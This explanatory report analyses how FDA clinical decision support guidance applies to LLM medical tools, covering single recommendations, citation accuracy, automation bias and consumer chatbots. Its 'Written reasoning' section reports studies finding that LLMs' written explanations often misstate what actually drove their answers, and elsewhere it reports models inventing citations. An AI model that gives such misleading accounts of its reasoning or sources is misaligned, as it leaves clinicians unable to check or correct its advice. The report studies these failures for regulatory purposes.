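One of the seven examples closely resembles something LLMs already do well. A radiologist examines a scan and dictates the findings, and the software summarizes them and suggests a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines. Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and Harvard Medical School, who said the example "opens the door for many LLM use cases". In 2022 the FDA would have regulated such a tool because it recommended a specific diagnosis, even though it processed only text and not the image.

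The opening is narrower than that remark suggests. Lotter himself expected little effect on traditional radiology AI, which analyzes images and remains subject to review. The diagnosis must also rest on accepted sources, as under Criterion 2, and the FDA expects a professional to review, revise and finalize the text. Lotter warned that the professional may not catch an LLM's wrong recommendation.

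Urgency also limits what software can do without FDA regulation. Two of the tools that the FDA says it will regulate use a radiologist's written findings, not the scan. One determines whether a patient with a suspected stroke should receive a particular drug, and the other whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke center. An LLM that read head CT reports in an emergency department and gave similar advice would also be a device.

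A developer can avoid depending on the single-recommendation policy by limiting the model to summaries or lists of options. The FDA includes summaries of patient data among the functions that meet Criterion 3, so a tool that only summarizes the findings probably qualifies for the exclusion itself. A tool that lists several options probably does too. In one of the FDA's examples, software uses a patient's age, sex and a radiologist's report of low bone density and small fractures to suggest several follow-up options, including periodic scans, exercise and referral to a specialist. The policy matters only when the model gives a single diagnosis. If the findings fit two diagnoses about equally well, the model should give both.

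The FDA has shown little sign of extending this flexibility to images. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reported the agency's reasons for refusing to exempt certain radiology AI from premarket notification. The agency said doctors may not learn a patient's true condition before a wrong output leads to a misdiagnosis. With a suspicious mammogram, for instance, they may need a biopsy to tell a true positive from a false one. This concern applies more to the suggested diagnosis, which may also need a biopsy to confirm, than to an LLM's summary, which radiologists can immediately compare with their own findings.

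### One antibiotic question, three answers

Suppose a doctor asks an LLM tool which antibiotic to give a patient whose infection is not an emergency. The doctor enters the patient's symptoms, allergies, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The tool retrieves an accepted guideline that lists three drugs, A, B and C. Assume the tool takes in only medical information and explains its answers well enough to meet Criterion 4, so only Criterion 3 is in doubt.

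The first patient is allergic to drug A, and drug B has already failed. The tool recommends only drug C. This is a specific treatment output, so it fails Criterion 3. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules here, because drug C is the only appropriate option left.

The second patient could take any of the three drugs. The tool ranks them C, A, B and explains the order. A ranked list meets Criterion 3, and since the tool also meets the other criteria, it is not a device. The doctor may well prescribe drug C in both cases, but the maker can rely on the statute only in the second.

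For the third patient, drugs A and C are equally reasonable, and the tool recommends only drug C. This may be sound medical advice, but under the strict interpretation the tool fails Criterion 3 and does not qualify for the policy, so the FDA could require premarket review. Under the looser interpretation, the policy would cover the tool. The FDA's antibiotic example does not settle which interpretation is correct, because the FDA never states that the patient's symptoms and history leave only one suitable drug.

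If any of these patients had sepsis, the tool would probably be a device whether it recommended one drug or three. Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, pointed out that choosing an antibiotic for a hospital patient can be urgent. A maker relying on the FDA's antibiotic example would therefore also have to say which patients the tool is for.

### Why variable answers make the condition harder to meet

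The same tool could give all three answers in one afternoon. The FDA classifies software functions by their intended use, and it would make little sense for a product's status as a device to change from one patient to the next. But whether only one option is appropriate depends on the patient, so applying the policy's condition requires looking at individual answers.

If a program chooses antibiotics by fixed rules, its developer can work through the combinations of inputs and ask clinicians to confirm that it recommends a single drug only where the guideline allows no alternative. An LLM's developer can check only a sample of its answers this way.

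Variation in an LLM's answers can show that a tool does not meet the condition. If the model recommends only drug A for a patient, then only drug C when the doctor asks again with the same facts, at least one answer falls outside the policy under the strict interpretation, because the two drugs cannot each be the only appropriate option. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence that a tool meets the condition, since a model may overlook the same good alternative every time.

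Whether the model suggests one drug or several also depends on the doctor's phrasing. A request for "the options" tends to produce a list, while "what should I give?" is more likely to produce a single drug. A doctor might also get a ranked list and then ask which drug the model would choose. If the model names the first one while the list is still on the screen, the whole exchange still resembles a ranked list. But the guidance does not address conversations, and a developer could not safely assume that an earlier list counts once the doctor has moved on to other questions.

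A tool that occasionally gives a single answer when it should give several probably still has the same purpose. All medical software makes some errors, and the statutory test depends on purpose. But if the maker's own tests show that the tool regularly leaves out reasonable alternatives, it is harder to describe it as giving a single answer only when appropriate. The guidance does not set a threshold for how often this can happen.

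### How a developer might meet the condition

The simplest approach is for the tool to list the options whenever more than one is reasonable. An LLM can write three options as easily as one, but a model told always to give three may invent a weak third one. A better instruction would be to include only options that the retrieved guideline supports for that patient, even if only one remains.

A conventional program, rather than the LLM, could count the appropriate options. It would take the guideline's options, remove those that an allergy or drug interaction rules out, and pass the rest to the model to explain. The model could then give a single recommendation only if one option was left. Showing each rejected drug and the reason for rejecting it would help the doctor notice a mistake, such as an allergy recorded in the wrong patient's chart. It would also give the developer a record of why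 the software treated the remaining drug as the only appropriate one. This design suits common conditions with clear guidelines better than open-ended questions, which may have no such list of options.

A developer could use a set of realistic cases to test whether its tool leaves out reasonable options. Several clinicians would independently decide which options they considered reasonable for each patient. If competent clinicians choose different drugs for the same patient, that is fairly good evidence that more than one is appropriate. The developer would put each case to the tool several times in different words and count how often it gave one option when the clinicians had accepted two. The FDA does not prescribe a test like this, but a company that had run one could defend its product much more easily than a company that had only added a disclaimer.

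The tool must also leave the decision to the doctor, because the policy covers only software that otherwise meets the criteria, and Criterion 3 still excludes software intended to replace or direct professional judgment. In all seven examples, a professional considers or reviews the output. A tool that recommends an antibiotic and waits for the doctor to write the prescription fits this pattern, but one that sends the order to the pharmacy unless the doctor objects fits it much less well, even if its label mentions professional review. When he announced the guidance, Makary similarly said that AI that automatically triggers an intervention, such as a change in ventilator settings, needs regulatory review. Many products will fall between these extremes, and in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA treats directiveness as a continuum.

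The tool will sometimes lack the information needed to determine how many options remain. If the chart has no allergy history, for example, the tool cannot determine whether drug A is suitable. It should then request the missing information, or list the drugs and explain what would rule each one out.

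## Whether a clinician can review the basis of an LLM's answer

An LLM tool that takes only text as input, draws on accepted guidelines and offers several options is still a device if it fails Criterion 4, which requires that a professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation. This is the hardest of the four criteria for generative tools to meet. A program that applies a guideline through fixed rules can display the rule it used, but an LLM produces its answer through billions of calculations, and nobody can simply read the reason from them.

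### What the FDA recommends disclosing

The FDA recommends that makers tell professionals:

- what the product is for, who should use it and for which patients
- what medical information it needs, how to obtain that information, why it is relevant and what quality it must have
- what general method produces the recommendations
- what data the developers relied on, so that professionals can judge whether the data represent their own patients
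- how the software performed in clinical validation studies, including any groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or varies widely
- which facts about the individual patient bear on the recommendation, and what is unknown, such as a missing or corrupted test result

The last item belongs in the software's output, but the rest can go in the labeling. According to Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), user manuals and help sections can also contain this information. The FDA wants plain-language background on the underlying sources even if the software is complex or proprietary. It also warns against information overload and recommends prioritizing what matters most to the decision.

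A maker can take a different approach if it also enables independent review. This flexibility matters most for training data, which the maker of an LLM tool often cannot describe in detail. The maker could argue that a doctor choosing a blood pressure drug needs the guideline and the patient's details, not a description of the text the model learned to write from. This argument is reasonable for a tool that quotes its sources, but less reasonable for one that answers from its training. Faegre Drinker warned that the more of a "black box" the software is to professionals, the greater the risk that the FDA will call it a device.

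### One tool that passes and two that fail

The FDA illustrates Criterion 4 with tools for kidney disease, mammogram follow-up and depression. All three give the doctor a list of options for a non-urgent decision and clearly identify their users and patients, but they differ in what else the doctor can see.

| | Kidney disease tool (not a device) | Mammogram tool (device) | Depression tool (device) |
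|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Identified, with data quality requirements | Not adequately disclosed | Identified |
| Evidence | Named practice guidelines, including how they were developed and the studies behind them | Size of the training set (100,000 cases from 10 sites) and summary performance, but not the mix of cases or whether the development and validation data were independent | A database of clinical studies, but not the full study reports |
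| Application to the patient | How the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, and whether any expected information is missing | No information on the key variables behind the recommendation | No indication of which studies best match the patient, and no warnings from the drug labels |

A doctor using the kidney tool can take a suggested treatment, find the relevant criterion in the guideline and check that the patient meets it. The depression tool comes close to meeting Criterion 4. Another FDA example, which does meet it, ranks cancer drugs by much the same method, comparing a patient's diagnosis and demographics with a database of clinical studies. It provides the full study reports, summarizes the strength of each study, identifies the studies that most closely match the patient and displays the warnings from the drug labels. The maker of the depression tool could apparently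 avoid regulation by showing doctors more information, without changing its algorithm.

The mammogram tool's maker could publish more about the 10 sites, but the FDA also objects that the doctor cannot tell which variables influenced the recommendation. This second problem is harder for an LLM maker to fix. A simple statistical model can report exactly which variables influenced its output, but an LLM's explanation of what influenced its answer may be wrong.

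These examples fit two meanings of "basis". It could mean the evidence for a recommendation, which a doctor can check without knowing how the software works. It could also include how the software reached the recommendation. A doctor can review the kidney tool's basis in either sense because the tool applies the guideline's own criteria, whereas an LLM can cite the right guideline for an answer it reached in some other way.

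### Decisions too urgent to review

Disclosing the basis of an answer is not enough when software supports a critical, time-sensitive decision, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review it. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias.

Urgent tools still cannot qualify for the exclusion, although the FDA dropped urgency from its general description of Criterion 3 in January 2026. Hardian Health reported that many readers wrongly concluded otherwise. The restriction remains under Criterion 4, and several of the FDA's device examples still cite both criteria. One example is software that sounds an alarm for sepsis, the body's extreme response to an infection. The FDA states that this software fails "Criterion 3 or 4" because it gives a specific diagnostic output or directive, including an alarm that supports time-critical decision-making. The most natural interpretation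 is that the specific output fails Criterion 3 and the urgency fails Criterion 4. The single-recommendation policy could excuse only the Criterion 3 failure. An LLM that read nurses' notes and warned of possible sepsis would therefore be a device, even if it quoted the right guideline and explained the warning perfectly.

The FDA does not specify how urgent a decision must be to count as time-critical. It treats a prediction of hospitalization for heart failure, based on daily readings, as support for a time-critical decision. But its examples of non-device software include standard order sets for admitting patients to critical care, provided they meet Criterion 4. The nature of the decision therefore seems to matter more than where the doctor makes it. This makes a general LLM tool hard to classify, because an emergency physician can ask it about a rash or a cardiac arrest. Its maker can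 state that the tool is not for urgent decisions, but that statement would carry little weight if the company also advertised the tool to emergency departments.

Cooley called the FDA's position controversial because physicians make urgent decisions throughout their practice. The firm pointed out that the agency's only citation on automation bias is a 2004 aeronautics paper. A recent sepsis experiment gives both sides some support. For *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood pressure drugs for patients in difficult written cases. The advice came from a conventional machine learning model, not an LLM, and was often poor. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made an optimal choice in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8%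 if they had always followed the recommendation. Across the study, the median decision took 106 seconds.

Physicians can improve on bad advice in under two minutes, at least when no real patient is waiting. But Sivaraman and colleagues found that they mostly did so by choosing a treatment close to the recommended one, which is different from reviewing the recommendation's basis. The physicians also moved toward the exact treatment recommended about as much when the advice was poor as when it was good. Their results were not significantly better than those of physicians without AI advice, who chose the optimal treatment 47.1% of the time.

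### Citations

When a decision is not urgent, the most obvious way for an LLM to show the basis for its answer is to cite sources. A citation helps only if the source exists and supports the claim, and if the doctor can check both quickly.

Models sometimes fail the simplest part of this test, which is to cite sources accurately. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five graders asked ChatGPT-5 about 70 orthopedic guideline recommendations and collected 2,736 references. ChatGPT-5 made up about 7% of them, and only 49% were correct in every detail. The most common error was a wrong PubMed ID, which wastes a doctor's time but does not necessarily mislead them.

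Retrieval should make an LLM less likely to invent sources, but a real source may still not support the claim it is cited for. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven LLMs on 800 medical questions and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even with web search, about 30% of the individual statements made by GPT-4o, now an old model, were unsupported.

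Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested newer models in conditions closer to those of a carefully designed product. They gave 14 LLMs the relevant sections of four US guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and asked them 222 synthetic clinical questions. Each model had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim, so that a doctor could check it without opening another document. A program checked whether the quotation appeared in the guideline, and another LLM judged whether it supported every point of the claim.

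The best model, gpt-5-mini, fully supported 78.3% of its claims in this way, and gpt-5.4 supported 75.6%. Claude-opus-5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims but fully supported only 37.1%. Its other claims were not necessarily false. Nearly all had partial support, and when Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share with full support rose to 85.1%, because the sections usually contained the evidence that the model had not quoted.

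That is still a serious shortcoming under Criterion 4, because a doctor can review only what the tool makes available, but it looks fixable. A maker could add a step that compares each claim with its quotation, searches for more text if something is missing, and removes the claim if the search fails. The results also give makers reason to test models for this directly, since a larger or newer model is not always better at it.

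A clinician could still review an LLM's answer poorly even if it quoted its sources well. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries first answered multiple-choice questions unaided. They then saw an answer with citations from CORA, a retrieval tool running on the LLM Llama-4 Scout, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

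Citations influenced these changes both when CORA was right and when it was wrong. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the correct answer 76.9% of the time if at least one citation seemed to support it, and 34.0% of the time if none did. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases where at least one did.

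The last comparison involves few cases, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign good and bad citations. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources generously. The result is still troubling for Criterion 4, because these physicians did the kind of review it envisages. They looked at the sources and judged each one, yet they often gave up a right answer after seeing a source that seemed to support a wrong one.

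### Written reasoning

An LLM can also write out the steps that supposedly led to its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. These steps read like a colleague's explanation, so they seem ideal for a doctor to review. Their value depends partly on whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model actually reached the answer.

There is good evidence that an LLM's explanation often does not reflect how it reached its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, describes experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which irrelevant features of a prompt influenced a model's answer, but its explanation never mentioned them. Arcuschin and colleagues later found that models also rationalize their answers after the fact under realistic prompts, at rates that vary widely between models. According to the review, no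 checklist of complete and correct reasoning can detect this, because a model can write a flawless argument that played no part in producing its answer. Researchers have to change something and observe whether the answer changes.

Two groups have tested whether LLMs' explanations are faithful to what affected their answers, using questions from medical licensing exams. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) used 30 questions about hypothetical patients and compared the facts that affected a model's answers with those that its explanations implied were important. GPT-3.5 received a moderate faithfulness score of 0.50, with wide uncertainty (0.18 to 0.77). The other LLMs scored lower, although some were newer and more capable.

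Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six mostly small or older models on 150 questions. They asked each model for its answer and the clinical concepts behind it, then removed those concepts from the question one at a time. Removing a concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time (21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong). Different models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited.

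These figures probably exaggerate the problem. If five findings point to pneumonia, a good doctor will still diagnose it without one of them, even though all five were real reasons. Correct answers to easy questions are especially likely to have more support than they need, which may explain why correct answers seemed less faithful than wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues warn that their test measures how sensitive the answer is to a change in the question, not what happens inside the model. The low overlap between models is also less worrying than it seems, since two doctors can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons.

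The reasons an LLM gives for an answer may not be the ones that produced it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of the model. The paper recommends continuing to use written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but checking that it reflects how the model reached its answer before relying on it as an explanation.

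How much an unfaithful explanation matters under Criterion 4 depends on what "basis" means. If the basis is the supporting evidence, a doctor can judge a written argument on its merits. A sound argument from a guideline to a drug is still sound even if the model did not use it. If the basis includes the variables that influenced the recommendation, as the mammogram example suggests, an unfaithful explanation misinforms the doctor about what they are supposed to review. Suppose a model recommends against surgery partly because of the patient's ethnicity, but its explanation discusses only lung function. A doctor could find every sentence accurate and still not know that ethnicity influenced the recommendation.

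Written reasoning might still help doctors notice errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave each 20 cases with scans. One group had no LLM, and the others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without an LLM and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning followed it 30.4% of the time, while those who saw a list followed its top diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time.

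Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify errors. Their figures support this when the explanation is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the plain diagnosis. Radiologists followed a wrong plain diagnosis only 25% to 31% of the time. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases against 75%), so part of the benefit may have come from better advice. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was not significant in the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Because the tool read scans, it would have been a device under Criterion 1 regardless of how it explained its answers.

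*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from an LLM helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased responses greatly reduced the benefit, and adding a chain of thought did not restore it.

### Published validation

A maker that cannot explain how its model reaches an answer can still test how often the answer is right and publish the results. The FDA recommends this, and it is probably the easiest of the three approaches for an LLM company because it does not require understanding the model. But validation measures performance across many patients, so it does not show a doctor why the tool recommended a particular drug for an individual patient. The mammogram tool failed Criterion 4 even though its maker disclosed summary performance.

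A model that does well on average can also do poorly in the cases where doctors most need help. Before their experiment with physicians, Sivaraman and colleagues tested the sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients. On their measure of expected outcomes, following the model was significantly better overall than the original clinicians' treatment. This advantage disappeared in two kinds of complex case, those with widely varying treatment options and those with abnormal results in several organ systems. The model seemed to do slightly worse than clinicians in these cases, though the difference could have been due to chance.

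The FDA's advice to describe groups for which a tool's performance is untested or highly variable is meant for this situation, but it works only if the maker examines the right groups. When Sivaraman and colleagues divided the patients by a standard score for severity of illness, they found no significant drop in performance. A company acting in good faith that checked only severity would therefore have missed the problem. Choosing the right groups is much harder for makers of open-ended LLM tools, because doctors can ask about any condition or combination of conditions.

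Validation also goes out of date when the maker changes the model, the instructions it receives or the documents it searches. A maker relying on a published study should at least identify which version was tested and repeat the test after significant changes. The maker could also limit the product to a narrow subject, such as blood pressure treatment in adults, so that a study can validate it meaningfully. Testing a tool that answers any question can provide only a sample of results.

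### What doctors do with wrong advice

This disclosure is meant to counter automation bias. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the software did not prompt them. Experiments mostly measure errors of commission.

Automation bias can greatly reduce a clinician's accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions and had first shown 10 correct ones to build trust, so the exact figures do not apply to ordinary practice. The review describes it as plausible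 that an LLM's fluent language makes the bias worse, but reports finding no study that had tested this directly.

Experiments with LLMs have found smaller effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment.

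That average covers all six cases, including the three with good advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Consulting the LLM was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reported that about 70% of participants did so. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows the harm from wrong advice but not whether the physicians would have done better on their own.

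*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared assisted and unassisted consultations. Thirteen Spanish family physicians conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In the assisted ones, a tool built on GPT-4o and a collection of more than 1,000 guidelines displayed possible diagnoses with brief rationales. Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. When the tool was wrong, assisted physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Unassisted physicians, who could not see the suggestion, gave it 38.8% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Much of what looks like deference to AI may therefore be errors that doctors would have made anyway. One author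 works for the company that makes the tool.

Expert review can also work well. In a randomized trial in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, Google's medical LLM. The cardiologists usually noticed them, and their assessments with AMIE's help contained fewer errors overall. AMIE corrected itself when they questioned it. The 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out mistakes they missed.

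Some of these results also create a tension between Criteria 3 and 4, because a list of options makes it easier for a tool to meet Criterion 3 but does not necessarily encourage the independent thinking that Criterion 4 is supposed to protect. The FDA preferred lists in 2022 because it was concerned about automation bias, but the radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues followed wrong advice most often when it came at the top of a list. In the sepsis experiment, physicians did slightly better with one recommended treatment than with two or three options, though the difference was not significant. One participant told Sivaraman and colleagues that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

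### Whether intending to enable review is enough

A developer could argue that most of these experiments are legally irrelevant because criterion 4 is worded in terms of intent. The software must be "intended for the purpose of enabling" independent review, and it must not be "the intent" that professionals rely primarily on its recommendations. Congress did not require doctors to carry out the review. On this interpretation, a company meets the criterion if it supplies the sources, explains the tool's limits and sincerely expects doctors to use their own judgment, even if many never open a source. Any resulting mistake would be a matter for state medical boards, as the industry coalition argued in its 2023 petition.

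The opposing argument is that Congress left this software unregulated because a professional would evaluate its recommendations before acting on them. If professionals routinely accept those recommendations, the software is in effect making medical decisions without review by either the FDA or a doctor. The FDA partly takes this view. When judging whether software allows independent review, it considers the level of automation and the urgency of the decision, which matter because of how people actually behave, regardless of how the maker hopes they will. A product's design is also evidence of its maker's intent, so a label telling doctors to check every source would not be very persuasive if the tool hid its sources behind three menus and offered a large button for accepting the recommendation.

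The word "enabling" supports a position between these two. Software enables review if the professionals it is meant for can realistically do so in the time they have. The developer is right that the statute does not require proof that every doctor does so. But software does not enable review if the basis it gives is missing or misleading, whatever the developer intended. Under this interpretation, the quotation tests by Zhang and colleagues are stronger evidence against a tool than the trial in Pakistan, because incomplete quotations prevent even a careful doctor from completing the review on the spot, while the Pakistani physicians could have checked other resources.

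The FDA also suggests that it looks beyond intent when it says that "in some cases, developers may need to perform usability testing" to find out whether their product meets Criterion 4. Testing would be unnecessary if a sincere statement of purpose were enough. The agency does not say which cases call for testing, what the test should involve or what score would pass.

A useful test of an LLM tool would include both correct and wrong answers, and both sound and misleading citations. Clinicians like the intended users would review them in about the time they have in practice, and the developer would count how many errors they caught with and without the sources. The experiment by Chanda and colleagues comes close to this design, and it shows why an overall gain in accuracy would not establish that clinicians can review the tool's answers. A good result would help a company defend its claim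 that they can. If the result were bad, the company would have its own evidence against that claim and would have to change the product or seek FDA review.

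## Health advice to patients and consumers, and the general-purpose chatbot

An LLM tool that answers a doctor's question about treatments for high blood pressure may be software that Congress excluded from the device definition, but the exclusion does not apply when a patient asks the same question and gets the same answer. The FDA's decision support guidance states that software functions that "support or provide recommendations to patients or caregivers" meet the definition of a device, and the January 2026 revision did not change this rule. Yet more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, and the FDA has not reviewed the product.

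### The rule on patients and caregivers

The rule follows from Criterion 3. The FDA gives the example of software that helps a diabetic patient calculate an insulin dose from carbohydrates eaten, blood glucose before the meal and expected exercise. The software fails Criterion 3 because it is not for a professional, and Criterion 4 because the decision is time-critical. Offering more options or explaining the calculation better would not make it meet Criterion 3, because the user would still be a patient.

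The single-recommendation policy doesn't cover patient-facing apps either. An app that tells a patient to take one particular drug fails Criterion 3 both because it names a single treatment and because its user is a patient, and the policy excuses only the first failure.

Some descriptions of the guidances could give readers the impression that the FDA has relaxed its rules for ChatGPT. Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy*, for example, introduces the guidances as addressing technologies such as wearables and AI "chatbots". It later explains, correctly, that the new enforcement discretion covers information for health care professionals.

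The rule also affects companies that sell only to doctors. Intended use depends partly on how a company distributes its product, so a tool described as "for clinicians" but open to anyone would be harder to defend than one that checks each user's professional license. The guidance does not require such a check.

The rule can also be read too broadly. Software that falls outside the exclusions is a device only if it also meets the device definition. A recipe app, for example, makes recommendations to many people who happen to be patients, but it is not a device. The FDA's statement appears in a discussion of recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition, and makes sense only for recommendations of that kind.

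The FDA adds that it supports wider access to safe and effective decision support for non-professionals, and that its older digital health policies still apply to such tools. A company that sells a chatbot without FDA review can therefore argue that the product has no medical purpose, that it only educates, or that it is a low-risk device of a kind for which the FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements.

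### What a general-purpose chatbot is for

The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) illustrates intended use with an app that turns on a light. The app is not a device if its maker offers it for lighting up objects in general, but if the maker promotes it to doctors as a light for examining patients, its intended use resembles that of an ophthalmoscope, which is a device. A chatbot that a company offers for writing, programming and answering questions resembles the general-purpose light, even if some people ask it about a rash.

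The FDA took a similar view of the underlying models in its 2024 discussion document. It wrote that foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks, generally "are not meant to have a specific medical device intended use". But if a company builds one into a product that has such a use, the FDA may regulate that product. The same model can therefore power an unregulated writing assistant and a regulated app that diagnoses skin disease. The app's maker would be responsible to the FDA for the app's safety, even if another company trained the model.

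The 2022 policy treats phones and computing services in much the same way. The maker of a hypothetical "BrandNamePhone" does not become a device manufacturer just because customers can run medical apps on the phone, as long as the maker does not market it for medical use. Companies that only provide web hosting or software development kits are not device manufacturers either. An AI company that sells health startups access to its model fits this description fairly well.

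A company's own chatbot is less like a phone, because a phone runs a medical program that somebody else designed, whereas a chatbot composes the medical advice itself. The FDA also treats a company as a manufacturer if it creates software that provides a medical device function through a website subscription. The comparison with phones therefore doesn't determine whether a chatbot is a device, which still depends on what its maker intends it to do.

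Under the Code of Federal Regulations, evidence of a product's intended use can include advertising and the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose it is neither labeled nor advertised for. If the FDA has already authorized a device or exempted it from premarket notification, the agency will not conclude that the company intends a new use solely because the company knows that health care providers use the device that way. This partial exception does not help a company whose unreviewed chatbot gives consumers diagnoses.

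OpenAI knows that people use ChatGPT for health, since it describes this as one of the product's most common uses. This knowledge is relevant but probably not enough to make ChatGPT a device. When the FDA explained its current rule in the Federal Register (2021), it rejected the argument that only promotional claims count. It cited a 1976 House report that allowed the government to consider how people use a product, and a case in which the court considered who bought surgeons' gloves and what they did with them.

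However, many of the cases the FDA cited involved sellers with no plausible innocent explanation. One sold balloons of nitrous oxide in the parking lot of a rock concert, and others sold synthetic drugs as incense or bath salts. ChatGPT, by contrast, is also used for nonmedical tasks such as writing letters and fixing computer code. If a company's knowledge that people use its product for medical purposes were enough by itself to make the product a medical device, search engines would be medical devices too.

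MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots "don't currently fall under the FDA's purview". That fairly describes current practice, but section 520(o) has no exclusion for chatbots. A company could bring its chatbot under FDA regulation by advertising it as a way to diagnose illness, even without changing the model.

It is less clear whether the model's own answers could have the same effect. The FDA considered a generative version of an app that reports known interactions between herbs and drugs. The model might also direct a patient to a different combination, which would be a treatment recommendation. The agency warned that an "insufficiently controlled" product could start to function as a regulated device, whatever its stated purpose. A general chatbot can start to function as one whenever somebody asks it what is wrong with them. The 2024 document was for discussion only, and it left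 open whether a company intends to provide such answers if it could prevent them but does not.

### Whether disclaimers count

The FDA can decide that other evidence of a company's intent outweighs its disclaimer. In the Federal Register, the agency quoted a 1985 appeals court decision that "self-serving labels cannot be allowed to mask the vendor's true intent". The products in that case were labeled "not for drug use", but the circumstances showed that the seller meant them as substitutes for cocaine. The FDA reasoned that if only express claims counted, companies could avoid regulation by saying nothing or something untrue.

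In the same document, the FDA accepted a point that helps AI companies, which is that claims may be particularly important when a product has no therapeutic or physiological effect. For instance, a court found that jars of honey were a drug because the seller claimed that honey cured various diseases. Text on a screen has no direct physical effect on the body, so a chatbot is arguably more like honey than nitrous oxide. But the FDA can also consider a product's design, and a chatbot, unlike honey, can answer questions about chest pain.

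FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025) to WHOOP, which sells a wearable fitness tracker, concerned a feature that gave users daily estimates of their blood pressure. The company argued that the feature was for wellness, not diagnosis. The FDA replied that measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure. It also cited a color-coded gauge that showed a target range, and the company's description of its products as delivering "medical-grade" insights. The company's disclaimers could not outweigh this design, and the FDA considered them ineffective because people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

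By this reasoning, a chatbot that readily names diseases would be in an even weaker position, because telling somebody they probably have hypertension is much closer to a diagnosis than giving them a blood pressure reading. But the letter is now a poor guide to what the FDA will do. SGB Media's *WHOOP Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reported that the agency had officially dropped it, and according to Foley & Lardner, the January 2026 wellness guidance allows some products to estimate blood pressure if their makers avoid medical claims.

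The 2021 rule is still in force, so the FDA may disregard a disclaimer that it does not believe. But its retreat over WHOOP suggests that it now gives more weight to a company's stated purpose, at least for wearables. A cautious chatbot company would make sure its product behaves as the disclaimer describes. A statement that the chatbot does not diagnose fits a model that explains several possibilities and suggests seeing a doctor, but not one that gives a confident diagnosis.

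### Education and reference

Much of what people ask chatbots would not make software a device even if a company advertised it for that purpose. The FDA does not regard electronic medical textbooks, dictionaries or first-aid encyclopedias as devices. It takes the same view of software for "general patient education", and gives examples that include:

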